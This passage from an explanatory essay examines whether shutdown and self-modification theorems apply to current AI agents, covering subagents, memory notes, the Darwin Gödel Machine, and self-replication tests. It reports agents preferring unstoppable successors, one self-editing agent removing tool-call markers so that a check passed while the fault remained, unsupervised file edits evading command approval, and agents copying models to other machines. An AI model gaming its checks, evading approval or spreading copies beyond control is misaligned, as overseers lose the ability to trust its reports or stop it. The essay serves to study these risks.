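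The agent also has no built-in reason to prefer a successor that people can stop. It values certain computations equally, whether it or a successor caused them to run. If an unstoppable successor would run more of them, the agent prefers it, just as the worker-agent prefers the machine without an off-switch. Under the original monotonicity principle, a designer couldn't correct this by making the agent dislike the running of a dangerous program. The agent would object only if the program interfered with computations it values.

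## Do the AI agents now in use have fixed action sets?

Most AI agents now in use are language models that act through *tools*, which are functions that the model calls by writing the function's name and some arguments. A program around the model runs the function and passes back the result. The designer decides which tools to offer, so the action set looks like a short, fixed list. In one setup from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the agent has six tools, which run commands, edit text files, save notes, keep a to-do list, delegate work and submit an answer.

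But the tool that runs commands accepts any text. The 95 characters on a standard keyboard can form about 4 × 10³⁹ different 20-character commands. If the designer counts every possible command as an action, A still doesn't change, but some of the actions in it start other programs, so it isn't a fixed action set in the sense the theorems need. The same command can also have different effects at different times. For example, "python run.py" runs whatever run.py contains, and the agent may have written that file a minute earlier. Hudson's penalty is therefore as hard to apply to commands as it was to keystrokes.

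### Subagents as an ordinary tool

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can start several subagents that work in parallel, such as one that looks for security risks and another that looks for missing tests. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Subagents*, Codex doesn't start them automatically and should use them only when the user explicitly asks. The user can switch between subagents and inspect what each is doing. If the user hasn't chosen a model for them, Codex can choose one, and it may pick a smaller, faster model for simple searches.

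AISI's *Deep Agent* describes an agent that decides when to delegate work to subagents. In mid-2026, this setup was part of the development version of Inspect, AISI's software for testing AI models. The agent's instructions encourage it to delegate work that is complex or independent of the rest. By default, it can start three kinds of subagent.

| Subagent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Gather information | Read files, list files, search text |
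| Plan | Break the task into steps | Read files, list files, search text |
| General | Do any part of the task | The same task tools as its maker |

With these defaults, the research subagent comes close to having a fixed action set, because it can't write a file or run a program. But it sends a summary to the agent that created it, which can do both. Naiff and Goel's point about an agent that persuades a human to act for it applies here, so a guarantee for the research subagent alone wouldn't cover the pair.

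The general subagent can do almost everything the agent that created it can. It can't delegate to further subagents unless the user raises a limit, and the user can also cap the time or money it spends. But the delegation limit applies only to the delegation tool, so a general subagent with the command tool can still start an ordinary program, which doesn't count toward the limit.

Any rules the user sets for approving actions apply to the main agent and all its subagents. In AISI's example, a human approves every command, and all other actions go through automatically. The agent can start a subagent without asking, but the human still has to approve each command the subagent runs. This is similar to Nayebi's rule that a spawned agent inherits its maker's safety goals, except that here the subagent inherits the supervision. It also has the same weakness. Editing a file needs no approval,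 so the agent can write a long program unsupervised, and the human then sees only the short command that runs it.

Agents like these often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that the operators can delete along with every program running inside it. Deleting the sandbox is like pressing the worker-agent's button, if that button had also stopped the machine. But isolation can fail. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* also covers the incident.

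Codex starts subagents because a user asked, and AISI's agent does so because its instructions recommend it, not for the reasons in the proofs. OpenAI and AISI both offer the feature because models become less reliable as a long conversation fills up with search results and test logs, so a subagent does the searching or testing and returns a summary. A language model isn't an optimal planner like Armstrong's agent, and the documentation gives no evidence that one would build a subagent to avoid an impact penalty. But these systems can create other agents, so a theorem that assumes no action does so doesn't apply to them.

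### Notes to a later self

The mildest way for an agent to change its own behaviour is to write notes. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding program shortens the conversation during a long task. AISI's agent saves its findings in a memory tool before this happens, and its instructions are to check the notes when it starts work.

Like ordinary learning, writing notes doesn't count as self-modification in Everitt and colleagues' model. But in practice, a note such as "skip the slow tests" works as an instruction to the agent's later self. Subagents can't access the notes by default. If the user lets a subagent write to them, it can also influence the agent that created it, because both use the same notes.

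### An agent that edits its own program

An agent that can edit the program around the model can change itself much more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system of coding agents that do this. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights (the numbers that training sets) never change, and a collection of Python code that supplies its tools and instructions. The system begins with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

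1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Its parent stays there too.

The system relies on test scores, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed proofs. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues then gave both agents different language models. They ran the system separately on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages.

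| Test | Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the original run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

In each row, both agents use the same model and only the surrounding code differs. Freezing a model's weights therefore doesn't freeze the agent's policy. One of the agents swapped a command that overwrote whole files for one that replaces a specific piece of text, so even the names of the available actions changed. Later agents made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best. *Live-SWE-Agent*, a system covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task.

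An edit can also destroy an agent's ability to edit code. This would be a trap in Kosoy's sense for an agent on its own, but the archive protects against it by keeping the earlier program. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest working version, one poor edit made later improvements harder.

The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these to save computing power, not for safety, and suggest making them editable in future. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems that already go further, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. That procedure may not include the tests that decide which changes to keep, but each such step lets the agent change more of the system.

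### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the same system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never called, such as a report that all the tests had passed. To detect this, they had the program add special markers to its records of real tool calls. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, averaging over three tasks.

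One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the check could no longer detect the fault, which remained. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting claims about tools that hadn't run.

The agent with the perfect score changed the records that the check depended on. It never touched the check itself, which the experimenters had hidden from it. The learning guarantee of Wang and colleagues requires that the agent can't reach the checks on self-modification. This case suggests that the agent must also be unable to reach anything those checks rely on. Zhang and colleagues did see less cheating of this kind when they hid the check than when they left it visible.

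The new code replaced the markers with a tidier format for recording tool calls, so the model may simply have been cleaning up, and the edit is weak evidence of intent. The system picks parents by their test scores, so it would have favoured the resulting agent whatever the model intended, even though the score was wrong. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent instead judges its successors by its own goal.

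### Weights and successors

Zhang and colleagues also imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and so produce a new model, but they leave this for later because training is expensive. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described agents that build and train models by themselves as a future development. AI systems already contribute to their successors, but they do so alongside a company's staff and other software.

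Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers all the code Anthropic merged, not just the code for training models, and Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

Claude also does some of the research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The test was scored on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale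 models.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, a single agent chooses its next policy in one action. At Anthropic, a successor instead comes from thousands of small changes that many copies of Claude write under human direction, so a designer who wanted to penalise "creating a successor" would have trouble deciding which change to penalise. But people can reject any of these changes before it takes effect, which the theorems on self-modification don't account for.

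That protection depends on how good the review is. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. Another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. This is a useful extra check, but Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai.

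### Copies on other machines

An agent could also create another agent by copying a model to a new computer and starting it there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the skills this requires with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. The evaluations are simplified, and AISI thought the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

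By May 2026, Palisade Research had measured the whole process in tests on a network of vulnerable machines. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in up to 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in up to 33%. Both copied the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, rather than their own, so the model they left running had been trained differently from the agent that copied it. This weakens Thornley's argument that the easiest helper for an agent to make is an exact copy, which would share its attitude to shutdown. An agent that can't read its own weights can't copy them, and a freely available model may be the easiest substitute. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using such agents to automate known attacks than about agents spreading on their own.

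The newest measurements come from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

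All these tests measure ability. That is the right thing to measure when checking a theorem's assumption that the action set is fixed, because an agent's action set includes every action it can take, even those it never would. Ability doesn't show that a model would copy itself unprompted, and AISI found only limited evidence of this outside controlled environments.

Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to multiply slowly, taking days to double in number, but to be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off. The original model could obey a stop command at once, as the worker-agent did, while its copies kept running.
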